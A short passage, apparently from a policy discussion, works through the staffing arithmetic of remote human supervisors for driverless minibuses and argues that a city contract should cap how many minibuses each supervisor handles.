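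With training, the drawback becomes expense, which grows with the number of supervisors. Suppose each minibus needs five minutes of help an hour. A supervisor with 12 minibuses would be busy for the whole hour, even if no two ever needed help at once. With six, the supervisor would be busy half the time, so a minibus that needed help would quite often have to wait. The company can cut its wage bill by giving each supervisor more minibuses, without changing how they drive. If the city wants to keep the 6 for tracing, its contract should limit how many minibuses one person may supervise.
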